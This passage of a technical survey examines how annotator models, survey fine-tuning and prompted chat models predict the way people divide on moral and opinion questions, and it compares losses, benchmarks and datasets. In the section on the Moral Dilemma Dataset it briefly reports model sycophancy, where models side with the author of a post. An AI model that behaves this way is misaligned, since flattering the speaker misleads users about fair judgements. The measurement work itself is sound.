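The same gaps make it hard to separate the annotators from the tweets they saw. The model takes the text as input, which helps, but two groups that share no tweets can't be compared directly. An annotator's identity can also indicate which batch of tweets a test item came from. Some of the ten-point gain may therefore come from the subject of the tweets rather than the annotators' views. Dataset builders could prevent this by having every annotator label a common set of items.

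### Training on the label and the distribution together

Accurate predictions about individuals may not combine into an accurate prediction about the group, so a model can be trained to predict both. *Disagreement Matters* (Weerasooriya, Ororbia and colleagues, 2023) does this with a network called DisCo ("Distribution from Context"). DisCo turns an item and an annotator's identity into two lists of numbers, combines them, and uses the result to predict three things: the annotator's answer to this item, the vote shares of everyone who judged the item, and the shares of the different answers that this annotator gives across all items. The loss penalises errors in all three. For a new item, DisCo makes one prediction for each annotator in the training data and averages the predicted answers.

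The experiments covered seven tasks, none of which required a moral verdict. In the closest one, annotators judged whether the writer of a post meant to offend, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the vote shares was 0.55 for DisCo and 0.89 for a plain network trained on vote shares. The strongest competitor pooled the votes on similar items and ignored who had cast them. DisCo had a lower divergence than this method on three tasks and a higher one on four, so modelling annotators had no clear advantage over pooling. Weerasooriya and colleagues suggest that pooling does better when there are many possible answers, because three or four votes per item then provide very little information.

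The comparison with CrowdLayer, the earlier design on which Ren and colleagues based their annotator layer, is more one-sided. CrowdLayer also learns how each annotator labels, but it does so to recover a single true answer. DisCo beat it on all seven tasks, and even the plain network beat it on six. When Weerasooriya and colleagues removed DisCo's two extra outputs, the divergence rose on five tasks, though only barely on one of them. Modelling individual annotators is evidently not enough unless the model is also trained to match the distribution of their labels.

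### A competition that scored both

The LeWiDi-2025 competition, which Leonardelli and colleagues organised, scored the two skills separately. Teams predicted the vote shares for each item in Task A and each annotator's answer in Task B. The rankings in the two tasks were similar, and the three leading systems all produced their vote shares by adding up predictions about individuals.

*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the system that won both tasks. It uses Gemma 3, an open language model from Google with 12 billion parameters. The prompt describes the task and the annotator, lists some of the annotator's past ratings (16 to 35 on average, depending on the dataset), and ends with the new item. The system takes the model's probability for each possible rating, repeats this for every annotator who judged the item, and averages the results. On two datasets it also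 mixed in the single most suitable answer for each annotator, because this had worked better in trial runs.

Sorensen and Choi then removed parts of the system. The table gives the distance from the actual vote shares, where lower is better. It uses Manhattan distance for irony and inference and Wasserstein distance for the other two.

| Version | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
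| Full system | 0.422 | 0.746 | 1.20 | 0.449 |
| Without demographic facts | 0.430 | 0.751 | 1.17 | 0.458 |
| With only one past rating | 0.448 | 0.851 | 2.27 | 0.484 |
| Organisers' baseline (same shares for every item) | 0.518 | 1.17 | 3.23 | 0.595 |

Past ratings mattered most for paraphrases, which annotators rated on an eleven-point scale. People use such scales differently, and a few examples can show how. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents the second-placed system, describes one annotator who gave a rating of 0 much more often than the others. Given ten past ratings per person, the models reproduced this habit and never predicted 0 for two other annotators who rarely used it. On a moral scale, a model could similarly learn that someone never gives the harshest rating, which would improve its predictions without revealing much about that person's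 values.

Ignatev and colleagues asked models such as GPT-4o for one label per annotator and then counted the labels. They noticed that the models often predicted a unanimous vote when people had split. In one case, someone reminisced about old Indian coins and got the reply "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators found the reply ironic, though nothing in the text makes this obvious. Taking only the most likely answer for each person probably made the problem worse, for the reason given in the example of three 60% predictions.

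The success of these systems in Task A is weaker evidence for the approach than it looks, because the winning system used a list of who had judged each item. The target was the vote share among those few people. If three lenient people and one strict one judged a reply, the system could predict a lenient result, whatever the wider population thinks. No such list exists for a moral dilemma that nobody has judged yet.

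Even with this advantage, modelling annotators was not always necessary. On the irony dataset, a team that used no information about annotators scored 0.428 in Task A, statistically tied with the winner's 0.422. Individuals were also hardest to predict on this dataset. The winning system got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common answer.

### Demographic facts or past answers

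Sorensen and Choi's system hardly benefited from demographic information such as age and gender. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Beyond Demographics*, where they trained language models to predict how individuals perceive a text. Adding gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve the predictions, but training on the individuals' own annotations improved them by a relatively large margin. This is plausible, since people with the same demographics can still disagree.

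*Learning Subjective Label Distributions via Sociocultural Descriptors* (Parappan and Henao, 2025) seems to contradict this. A language model lists values that might lead people to call a text safe or unsafe, and a small network combines these with facts about the annotator, such as age, race and country, but not the annotator's identity. The paper uses three datasets of toxic or offensive text to compare this method with a model that has one head per annotator. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen "unsafe" rating than to a randomly chosen "safe" one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

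| Dataset | Ratings per item | AUC, heads | AUC, descriptors | Correlation with item shares, heads | Correlation with item shares, descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 66 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| DICES-350 | 104 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| D3 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The two models also represent the text differently, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the demographic facts. The heads may also have had too little data to learn from, since the gap in AUC was smallest on DICES-350, where every annotator had rated every conversation. Both sets of findings fit the explanation that a person's own answers are more informative than their demographic profile, but that a profile can be better than a head trained on very few answers. This is not a firm rule, as one LeWiDi team found that nationality and ethnicity improved its RoBERTa model.

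Parappan and Henao also report nearly perfect calibration, but their test is poorly suited to this purpose. It checks whether, on 90% of items, the actual share of "unsafe" ratings falls within the middle 90% of the probabilities predicted for individual annotators, and likewise for narrower ranges. A model that predicted every rating correctly would fail this test. If it gave six people a probability of 1 and four people a probability of 0, the actual share of 0.6 would fall within the wide ranges on every such item and within the narrowest ranges on none. The correlations in the table are more informative.

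The question is still open for moral labels. Ren and colleagues did not have access to the information about annotators, including their politics, that was collected for the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus.

### Dissenters and strangers

Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* that models predicted annotators less accurately the more those annotators disagreed with others. They ran 15 algorithms on 46 datasets of ratings, including Social Chemistry, which covers social and moral norms. They measured each annotator's disagreement by how often other people gave the same text a different rating. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement raised the mean squared error by 0.025 of the squared range of the scale, or 0.4 on a five-point scale.

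If the predictions for dissenters drift towards the majority view, adding up the predictions will overstate the majority's share. This drift is a guess, because Lowmanstone and colleagues measured the size of the errors but not their direction. Unlike Ren and colleagues, they held out individual ratings at random, and their training data always included at least one other rating of each test text. Those ratings make conformists easier to predict and dissenters harder, so the difference in error between the two groups may be smaller for texts that nobody has rated.

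The number of ratings an annotator had contributed made no significant difference, which is surprising given the trouble that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had with sparse heads. This may be because several of the 15 algorithms share information between annotators, and some simply predict averages.

A model with one head per annotator has no head for someone who contributed no ratings. For the fixed adjustment of Ren and colleagues, a sensible default is to set it to zero, which treats the newcomer as a typical member of the team. Demographic facts allow a more specific guess, but everyone with the same profile then gets the same prediction. Parappan and Henao also leave open whether their model would work in a population with a different cultural mix.

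Asking the newcomer for a few judgements looks more promising. Sorensen and Choi note that their system could adapt to a new person by putting those answers in the prompt, with no further training. The competition didn't test this, because every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data. A proper test would hold out people as well as items, and then check whether the summed predictions match those people's vote shares.

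## Fine-tuning language models on survey answers

Pollsters have measured the share of people in various countries who give each answer to some moral questions. Researchers can use these shares as soft labels and train a language model to predict them from a description of the group, without modelling individual respondents.

### One survey item, step by step

For example, the French answers on extramarital affairs in Pew's 2013 survey, adjusted slightly to add up to 1, give target shares of 0.12 for "morally acceptable", 0.48 for "morally unacceptable" and 0.40 for "not a moral issue".

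The prompt describes the group and then asks how someone from France would judge a married person who has an affair. It lists the answers as (A) morally acceptable, (B) morally unacceptable and (C) not a moral issue, and ends where the letter should come. Letters are convenient because each one is a single token, while a full answer may take several. The researcher applies the softmax to only the model's raw scores for A, B and C. Scores of 1.0, 4.8 and 2.4 give 2%, 90% and 8%. The model gives the most common answer the highest probability, but it gives the other two a combined 10% when they should have 52%.

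A training step lowers the score for B and raises the scores for A and C. As with other soft labels, the size of each change is proportional to the difference between the predicted share and the survey share. For B, the predicted share is 0.42 higher than the survey share. The step changes weights that the model also uses for other prompts, so training on French answers can improve or worsen a prediction for Spain.

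### The direction of the divergence

The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions. With *p* for the survey and *q* for the model, the two versions are

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The forward version, on the left, averages over the answers people gave, while the reverse version averages over the answers the model predicts. For the French example, the forward value is 0.56 and the reverse value is 0.40.

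They differ most when a model neglects a minority. Suppose it gives "acceptable" almost no probability and divides the rest between the other two answers in the right proportion:

| Predicted share for "acceptable" (true share 12%) | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 0.01% | 0.74 | 0.13 |

In the forward version, the neglected answer contributes 0.12 × ln(0.12/*q*), which grows without limit as *q* shrinks. In the reverse version, *q* multiplies the logarithm, so the answer adds almost nothing to the sum and the loss never exceeds 0.13. Both versions are lowest when the prediction matches the survey exactly, so the direction would not matter for a perfect model. A real model has to compromise between thousands of items, and the reverse loss adds only a small penalty when the model gives a 12% minority answer almost no probability.

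*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) uses forward KL divergence for this reason. This loss should train a model identically to soft-label cross-entropy, since the two differ only by the entropy of the survey shares, which training doesn't change. However, *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarity score of 0.881 with forward KL divergence but only 0.809 with cross-entropy, where 1 is perfect. If both losses used the full survey shares, something else in the setup must have differed.

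### An early attempt with moral surveys

Ramezani and Xu fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on the moral questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's 2013 survey. For each respondent, they wrote a sentence stating, for example, that a person in Kenya believes divorce is never justifiable. They then continued the model's ordinary training on these sentences, rather than using answer letters or shares. Common answers appeared more often, so the training data preserved the distribution of answers.

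The evaluation instead compared the model's probabilities for favourable and unfavourable endings, such as "always justifiable" and "never justifiable", and correlated the difference with each country's average rating. The last column of the table gives the correlation with English speakers' ratings of 100 actions, which was 0.80 before tuning.

| Training survey | Held-out data | Before tuning | After tuning | English norms after tuning |
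|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | Random topic–country pairs | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| World Values Survey | 11 countries | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| World Values Survey | 4 topics | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Pew | Random topic–country pairs | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Pew | 8 countries | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Pew | 2 topics | −0.15 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

In every case, fine-tuning improved the model's fit across countries but worsened its fit to English norms. Ramezani and Xu see this as a trade-off between knowledge of many cultures and knowledge of one. Some of the loss may be ordinary forgetting, since the training data covered at most 19 topics and the loss was larger after training on Pew's eight.

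The gains are also less impressive than they look, because the correlation covers all pairs of topics and countries. A model therefore scores higher for predicting that people almost everywhere object to stealing more than to divorce. For a new country, predicting the other countries' average for each topic might score well, but the paper does not report that baseline.

The tuned model did get better at predicting which topics countries disagree about. On the World Values Survey, the correlation between predicted and actual spread across countries rose from 0.58 to 0.89. That spread measures disagreement between national averages, not within a population.

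### Four kinds of new data

A model tuned on French answers about affairs can be tested on new respondents (other French people answering the same question), new questions (French answers about gambling), new groups (Spanish answers about affairs) or new years (French answers ten years later). Success on one test is weak evidence of success on the others, because the training data contain a different part of the answer in each case. The survey already gives a good estimate for other French respondents, but the model has to work out the split on gambling from what it has learned about France and about gambling.

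### New questions

Suh and colleagues built a dataset called SubPOP from Pew's regular surveys of American adults. Its training part has 3,229 questions, with answer shares for 22 groups such as Southerners, Protestants and people who earn less than $30,000. They tuned several models with low-rank adaptation, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. They then tested the models on about 500 other Pew questions, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The numbers are Wasserstein distances, averaged over questions and groups:

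| Prediction | Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), untuned | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters), untuned | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters), tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Random resample of the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

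The untuned smaller model was hardly more accurate than giving every answer an equal share. The last row shows roughly how much error would come from the choice of respondents alone. Tuning improved the larger model substantially, removing 41% of its error above that level on the Pew questions and 50% on the General Social Survey.

When Suh and colleagues trained the smaller model on just each group's most common answer, its distance on the Pew questions fell only to 0.163. Most of the gain evidently came from training on the full shares of answers.

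More training data would improve the models, but slowly. A quarter of the training set gave 72% to 78% of the improvement from the full set. Suh and colleagues extrapolate that 25 times as much data would bring one of their models to 0.07, still more than twice the floor. Getting that much data from new questions alone would take about 80,000 of them. Pew runs about 20 of these surveys a year, so if each survey had as many usable questions as those in SubPOP, collecting them would take more than 60 years.

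Tuning helps partly because it corrects the model's overconfidence. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on Pew questions about political and social opinion. Tuning reduced the mean Wasserstein distance on unseen questions from 0.22 to 0.13. Dividing the untuned model's scores by a single fitted temperature reduced it to 0.17, which is more than half of the improvement, without changing any weights. On a rating scale, however, a higher temperature tends to pull the average answer towards the middle, as Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*.

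Jo also trained models on single topics, such as religion, gender or the environment, and tested each model on the other topics. Training on one topic improved predictions on another in all but one combination. The improvements were largest between related topics, for example from politics to trust in institutions. Jo infers that opinions on different topics are connected. That probably explains why predictions improved more for some pairs of topics than for others, but a general reduction in overconfidence would help on every topic, related or not.

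### New groups and countries

Suh and colleagues included no age groups in their training data, but fine-tuning still reduced the prediction error for 18- to 29-year-olds from 0.185 to 0.096. Across all the groups missing from the training data, it closed an average of 43% of the gap to the error floor, nearly as much as the 47% for groups in the training data.

A model could achieve this by getting better at predicting Americans' answers in general while ignoring the group in the prompt. To check, Suh and colleagues prompted the model for one group's answers and compared them with another group's. Real answers differ more between people with very different levels of education than between people with similar levels. The tuned model's predictions showed this pattern and the untuned model's did not, even though the tuned model had been trained on only two of the six levels. So the tuned model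 did respond to the group description.

Cao and colleagues found a much smaller effect for countries. They trained on 150 questions from the World Values Survey in 46 countries, then tested on other countries, other questions, or both. As a control, they replaced the country in the test prompt with a random one. They also shuffled the order of the answers. The scores below, for a Llama 3 chat model with eight billion parameters, are one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so higher is better.

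| Test | Untuned | Tuned, wrong country | Tuned, right country | Tuned, shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known questions, African countries | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 | 0.820 |
| Known questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| New questions, known countries | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 | 0.753 |
| New questions, African countries | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.761 |

Most of the improvement remained when the prompt named the wrong country. For known questions in African countries, fine-tuning raised the score by 0.231, and the right country name accounted for only 0.055 of that. The model had mainly learned how people in general answer survey questions. Cao and colleagues also found that predictions varied less from country to country than the real answers did, with or without fine-tuning.

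The paper calls the loss from shuffling the answer options small, and it is small compared with the gain from fine-tuning. But on known questions, shuffling worsened predictions more than naming the wrong country did. Anyone using such a model to study cultural differences should therefore average its predictions over several answer orders.

Answers to new questions were harder to predict than answers from new countries. This makes sense, since a model trained on a question's answers from 46 countries can give a decent answer for a 47th without knowing anything about that country. Ramezani and Xu's results on the World Values Survey show the same pattern, with correlations of 0.76 for new countries and 0.51 for new topics. The difficulty matters in practice because people are most likely to want predictions for questions that no pollster has asked.

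### New respondents

If a pollster has already asked a sample of people a question, the obvious estimate of how everyone else would answer is the share of the sample that gave each answer. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, criticize earlier work on fine-tuning for omitting a comparison with this estimate. They drew samples of 1,000 to 4,000 people from five large surveys and tried to predict the share of each answer in the full data, separately for each combination of five or six background traits.

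Dividing a sample this finely leaves few answers in each group, so a model has room to improve on the sample's own shares. Those shares had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.135 from the full data. Ordinary tuning on them reduced the distance to 0.121 for a model with four billion parameters, but the model's Jensen–Shannon divergence was no better than the sample's (0.012 for both).

Distribution Shift Alignment adds a second training stage that uses differences between groups. Suppose 80% of young city dwellers and 67% of young villagers accept divorce. The odds of acceptance are 4 to 1 in the city and 2 to 1 in the village, or half as high. If half of old city dwellers accept divorce, the same shift gives old villagers odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. When the sample includes only a few old villagers, this estimate can be better than the share observed among them. Huang and colleagues prove that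 a rule of this kind is exact if each background trait affects the answers independently of the others. Their training uses a related rule for rating scales, which shifts the quantiles of one group's ratings to match another's.

The second stage lowered the average distance to 0.106. In 94% to 99% of groups, depending on the survey, the result was closer to the full data than the sample's own share was, compared with 48% to 63% for ordinary tuning. The method needed 53% to 69% less data than the plain sample to reach the same accuracy, though its advantage was marginal for large samples.

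This may not require a language model. Ordinary logistic regression without interactions also assumes that traits act independently, and it also uses information from larger groups to estimate smaller ones. Huang and colleagues did not include regression in their comparison. The paper also prints its loss in the reverse direction, which would make the loss infinite if nobody in a small group chose one of the answers. Presumably the code smooths the answer shares or uses the forward direction.

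They also tried the method on Cao and colleagues' new questions and countries, and it reduced the distance in every case. However, their figures for ordinary tuning match Cao and colleagues' published results to three decimal places, even though the published Qwen results are for different models from the ones named in the table. Some of the apparent gain for Qwen may therefore come from the change of model. For Llama 3, where the models seem to match, the distance fell from 0.081 to 0.064 on new questions and from 0.073 to 0.064 on new countries.

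### New years

None of these studies trained a model on older surveys and then tested it on later ones. In Suh and colleagues' work, 12 of the 14 Pew surveys in the test set came before all the surveys in the training set. Jo avoided the issue of timing in the cross-topic experiment by using surveys from only a few years. The example prompts in SubPOP and in Cao and colleagues' dataset contain no date, so a model would give the same prediction for 2013 and 2025.

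This is a serious gap for moral questions, since opinion can shift as much as it did on divorce in Kenya. A fair test would be to train a model on Pew's 2013 answers, have it predict the 2025 ones, and compare its predictions with a forecast of no change. The no-change forecast might be hard to beat on many questions. Beating it would require information about how opinion has moved, from newer text or other surveys.

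### Effects on other abilities

A pretrained model has only learned to predict text. Developers usually turn it into a chatbot by training it to follow instructions, which tends to concentrate its probability on one answer. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared these two kinds of model with one they had trained to give varied answers. Their training data come from more than 40 sources, many of which record several answers from the same person. Each training example describes a task and then lists answers in random order, and the model learns to predict each answer from the description and the answers before it. They trained on individual answers rather than on each answer's share of the total, and went through the data only once so that the model would not memorise them.

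These are the Jensen–Shannon divergences on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's global surveys that was not in the training data:

| Model | Pretrained | Chatbot version | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

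The chatbots did worst on all seven test datasets. Spectrum Tuning did better than the pretrained models in ten of 21 comparisons, about the same in ten and worse in one. The pretrained models were therefore a strong baseline, but they put only about half of their probability on the permitted answers, and the scores used in these comparisons ignore the rest. Spectrum Tuning raised that share to over 90%.

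Training a chat model on survey shares can restore much of its lost accuracy. On Suh and colleagues' Pew questions, tuning reduced the distance for the chat version of Llama 2 from 0.308 to 0.109, almost as low as the tuned pretrained model's 0.106. On the General Social Survey, the tuned chat model was still clearly worse than the tuned pretrained model, at 0.148 compared with 0.121.

How much fine-tuning weakens other abilities varies. On standard tests with one right answer, Sorensen and colleagues found that their models did about as well as the pretrained ones and generally worse than the chatbots. After training on opinions, Jo's model became less accurate and less certain on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, perhaps because it had learned to spread its probability over the answer letters. Its answers to open questions did not noticeably change.

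A second model, which Jo trained on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, improved on the knowledge test but got worse at stories and jokes. It stopped about a third of its stories before the end and often left out the punchline of a joke. Jo describes this as a loss of creativity, but the model may have just learned to stop after a few words. Either way, anyone who fine-tunes a model on survey answers should probably keep it separate from the one that talks to users.

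### Which studies tested moral items

| Study | Moral items in the test | New respondents | New questions | New groups or countries | New years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramezani and Xu | All, scored on country averages | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suh and colleagues | No separate score; US political and social opinion | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cao and colleagues | Main moral section left out | No | Yes | Yes | No |
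| Huang and colleagues | No separate score | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sorensen and colleagues | No separate score | No | Yes | No separate score | No |
| Jo | No separate score; US political and social opinion | No | Yes | No | No |

Some opinion questions are close to moral questions, such as an example in Suh and colleagues' paper about whether legal same-sex marriage is good or bad for society. But accuracy on a mixture of questions about guns, news and privacy may not carry over to judgements of abortion or euthanasia.

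Cao and colleagues came closest to testing this. Their data include 35 questions on religious and ethical values, but they used these only for validation (checking the model during development) and left them out of their results tables. Swapping this block with one of the test blocks would show how well a tuned model predicts how people within each country divide on moral questions it has not trained on. They have released their code and data, so the experiment would take fairly little effort.

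## Asking general-purpose models for the distribution

Fine-tuning requires access to a model's weights and a supply of votes or survey answers, and most people who want a forecast have neither. They can instead use a general-purpose chat model such as Claude or ChatGPT, which has learned a good deal about human opinion from its training text. They can ask it how people would judge the man who won't lend his sister his car, but the result depends heavily on how they ask.

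### Four ways to ask

The most direct way to get the distribution is to read the model's *answer probabilities*, by applying the softmax to its raw scores for "acceptable" and "unacceptable". This takes one query, but some companies do not reveal the scores. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which tested GPT-5.2 and four other models, had to leave out Claude for this reason. It also had to switch off reasoning, the text that many recent models write before they answer, because the method cannot extract the probabilities once the model has written this text.

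*Repeated sampling* means asking the same question many times and counting the answers, and it works with any model. If the model answers immediately with one token at a temperature of 1, the counts estimate the same probabilities, with some added random error. At a temperature of 0, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the counts can't show any division of opinion.

Both methods ask the model for a verdict and treat its inconsistency as if it were disagreement among people. A *verbalized distribution* is instead the model's stated estimate of the percentage of people who would choose each answer. A model could call the refusal acceptable every time and still write that 40% of people would object.

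The fourth way is a *panel*. Its members can be different models, or one model that plays different personas, such as a retired woman from Ohio. If six of ten models always accept the refusal and the other four never do, the panel's share is 60%. But there is no particular reason to expect models from different companies to divide as people do. Personas connect the panel to a real population, though models tend to play them as stereotypes.

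### Stated percentages against repeated answers

Ni and colleagues compared verbalized distributions with repeated sampling in 120 pairs of otherwise identical set-ups. The tasks covered hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers, not moral judgements. On randomly chosen items, verbalized distributions were closer to the annotators' distributions in 92.5% of the pairs and tracked the amount of disagreement better in 95%. On items where annotators were sharply divided, they were closer in 98.3%. Sampling was better only at predicting the majority label.

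The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling, because the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label. A model that followed it perfectly would give the majority label all ten times. Ten answers also give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of 0.16 for an even split. Still, the result is so lopsided that a better sampling prompt would probably not reverse it.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with political surveys. The study compared eight methods on ten open models, producing 32 million simulated answers. Each prompt described a real respondent, and the study averaged the results within groups such as women or residents of one state. Verbalized distributions reduced the total variation distance by 0.22 and 0.30 on two German election surveys, compared with answer probabilities. On the 2016 American election,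 the reduction was only 0.03 and not statistically significant.

In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), a panel of personas predicted American opinion better when each persona gave percentages than when each cast one vote. Adding personas beyond about 30 brought little improvement.

### SimBench and the effect of chat training

The broadest test so far is SimBench, which Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) built from 20 datasets. They include opinion surveys, personality tests, economic choices and the Moral Machine's accidents. For each question, the model receives a description of the group and has to predict the share of people who chose each answer. The score compares the prediction *q* with equal shares *u*, using total variation distance from the human shares *p*:

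$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{TV(p,q)}{TV(p,u)}\right)$$

A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction of equal shares scores 0. In the car story, people split 60 to 40, so equal shares are off by 0.1. A prediction of 65% is off by 0.05 and scores 50, while a prediction of 90% is off by 0.3 and scores −200. If people split evenly, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined, so Hu and colleagues replace the denominator with its average over the whole dataset. If that average were 0.25, the prediction of 90% would score −20.

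Of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, scored highest with 40.8. Ten models scored below zero, meaning their predictions were worse than assuming equal shares for all answers. Larger models generally did better. The leading models predicted answers to ordinary opinion surveys well but did worse on the Moral Machine, which suggests they are weaker at predicting judgements about moral dilemmas. However, the Moral Machine's accident scenarios force a choice that most people would prefer to avoid, so these results may not apply to everyday moral questions.

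Hu and colleagues also compared 13 pretrained models with their chat versions. On questions where people mostly agreed, chat training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people became more divided, and chat training lowered the score when the entropy of their answers exceeded about 0.8 of its maximum. With two possible answers, that corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. The car story, at 60 to 40, is in the range where chat training lowers the score.

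Their explanation is that pretraining works like forward KL divergence, while later training works like reverse KL and rewards the model for concentrating on one high-scoring answer. A statistical analysis split the effect of chat training into a gain of 6.5 points, probably from following instructions better, and a loss of 1.7 points from less varied answers.

Hu and colleagues read answer probabilities from the pretrained models but asked the chat models for percentages, because each kind of model does best that way. Part of the pattern could therefore come from the method of asking rather than the training. In the Spectrum Tuning experiments, which don't have this problem, chat versions also matched survey answers less well than pretrained models.

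### Does reasoning help?

Ni and colleagues tested whether models predict disagreement better when they first write out the considerations on each side. They used ordinary chat models and models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which developers had trained to reason at length by rewarding correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics. The table gives the average distance between the models' predictions and the annotators' shares on disputed items, where the minority was between a third and a half. The last column is for a small model that Ni and colleagues fine-tuned on human labels.

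| Task | Chat model, direct answer | Chat model, reasoning first | Reasoning-trained model | Small fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.094 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.246 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 | 0.148 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 | 0.153 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 | 0.138 |

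Ordinary models did better when they reasoned before answering. On every task, reasoning-trained models did worse than ordinary models that reasoned first, but they usually beat those that answered directly. Most of this advantage over direct answering disappeared when the prompt included example items. Making the reasoning-trained models reason for longer rarely helped.

Ni and colleagues read 40 of the cases in which two of the large models made different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning-trained model focused on the annotation guidelines, as though every annotator would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model considered people's different backgrounds. The reasoning-trained model's focus is consistent with training on problems that have one right answer.

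None of the language models did well in absolute terms. Because of how Ni and colleagues selected the disputed items, forecasting 50% for every item would give an error of at most 0.17, which is better than all fifteen language-model averages in the table. That forecast would fail on ordinary items, though, and the models weren't told that these items were disputed.

Other studies found that reasoning made little difference. On SimBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8 without reasoning and 39.5 with it, while OpenAI's o4-mini went from 27.8 to 29.0 when it reasoned more. Ahnert and colleagues found no consistent benefit either. Reasoning evidently helps much less with predicting how people divide than with mathematics, at least in models from 2025.

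### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

Russo and colleagues ran the most direct test on moral judgements. They collected 22,451 posts made in the second half of 2024 on the Reddit forum that also supplied the Anecdotes. They kept only votes for or against the post's author, which make up 98.6% of the judgements.

Language models train on a lot of Reddit text, so a model might reproduce a thread's verdict from memory. To reduce this risk, Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o mini retell each post without the forum's typical wording. They then asked the same model three times whether each retelling resembled a post from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgements, or 32 per dilemma.

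The filter checks whether one model recognises the style of a text, not whether a model has memorised the content. Another model might recognise texts that GPT-4o mini missed. Discarding 93% of the posts may also leave an unusual selection. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025 to reduce the overlap with training data. This is simpler and keeps the original text, but a model released in late 2026 may well have trained on those posts.

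The retelling also reduced sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with whoever is speaking. On the original posts, the models' answers had a KL divergence from the votes of 0.12 when over 90% of voters supported the author, and more than 0.35 when over 90% opposed the author. After the retelling, the figures were 0.12 and 0.14.

This improvement also makes the comparison less exact, because the voters judged the original post and the models judged a summary. Russo and colleagues showed the originals to one group of people and the summaries to another. On factual questions about the story, the second group gave the first group's most common answer 86% to 92% of the time. They did not check whether both groups would reach the same moral judgement. The prompt also asks about "the main actor", and a third-person summary can make it unclear who that is. In the story of the supervisor who disciplines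 her own sister, either sister could be the main actor, and a model that judges the wrong one will probably give the opposite answer. Some of the measured gap may come from this confusion.

The published paper reports that 63% of the votes were against the author and 27% in favour. In the preprint, Russo and colleagues reverse these figures. The preprint is probably right, since voters in the Anecdotes also sided with the author more often than not. Neither version explains why the figures add up to only 90%.

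### How far the models were from the voters

For each dilemma, Russo and colleagues asked a model for a verdict and a short rationale once for every human vote. The gap is the absolute difference between the human and model shares of "acceptable" verdicts, averaged over all dilemmas.

| Method | Gap at temperature 0 | Gap at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of models | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
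| o3-mini | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Personas based on commenters' Reddit activity | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Personas with sampled age and gender | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 |

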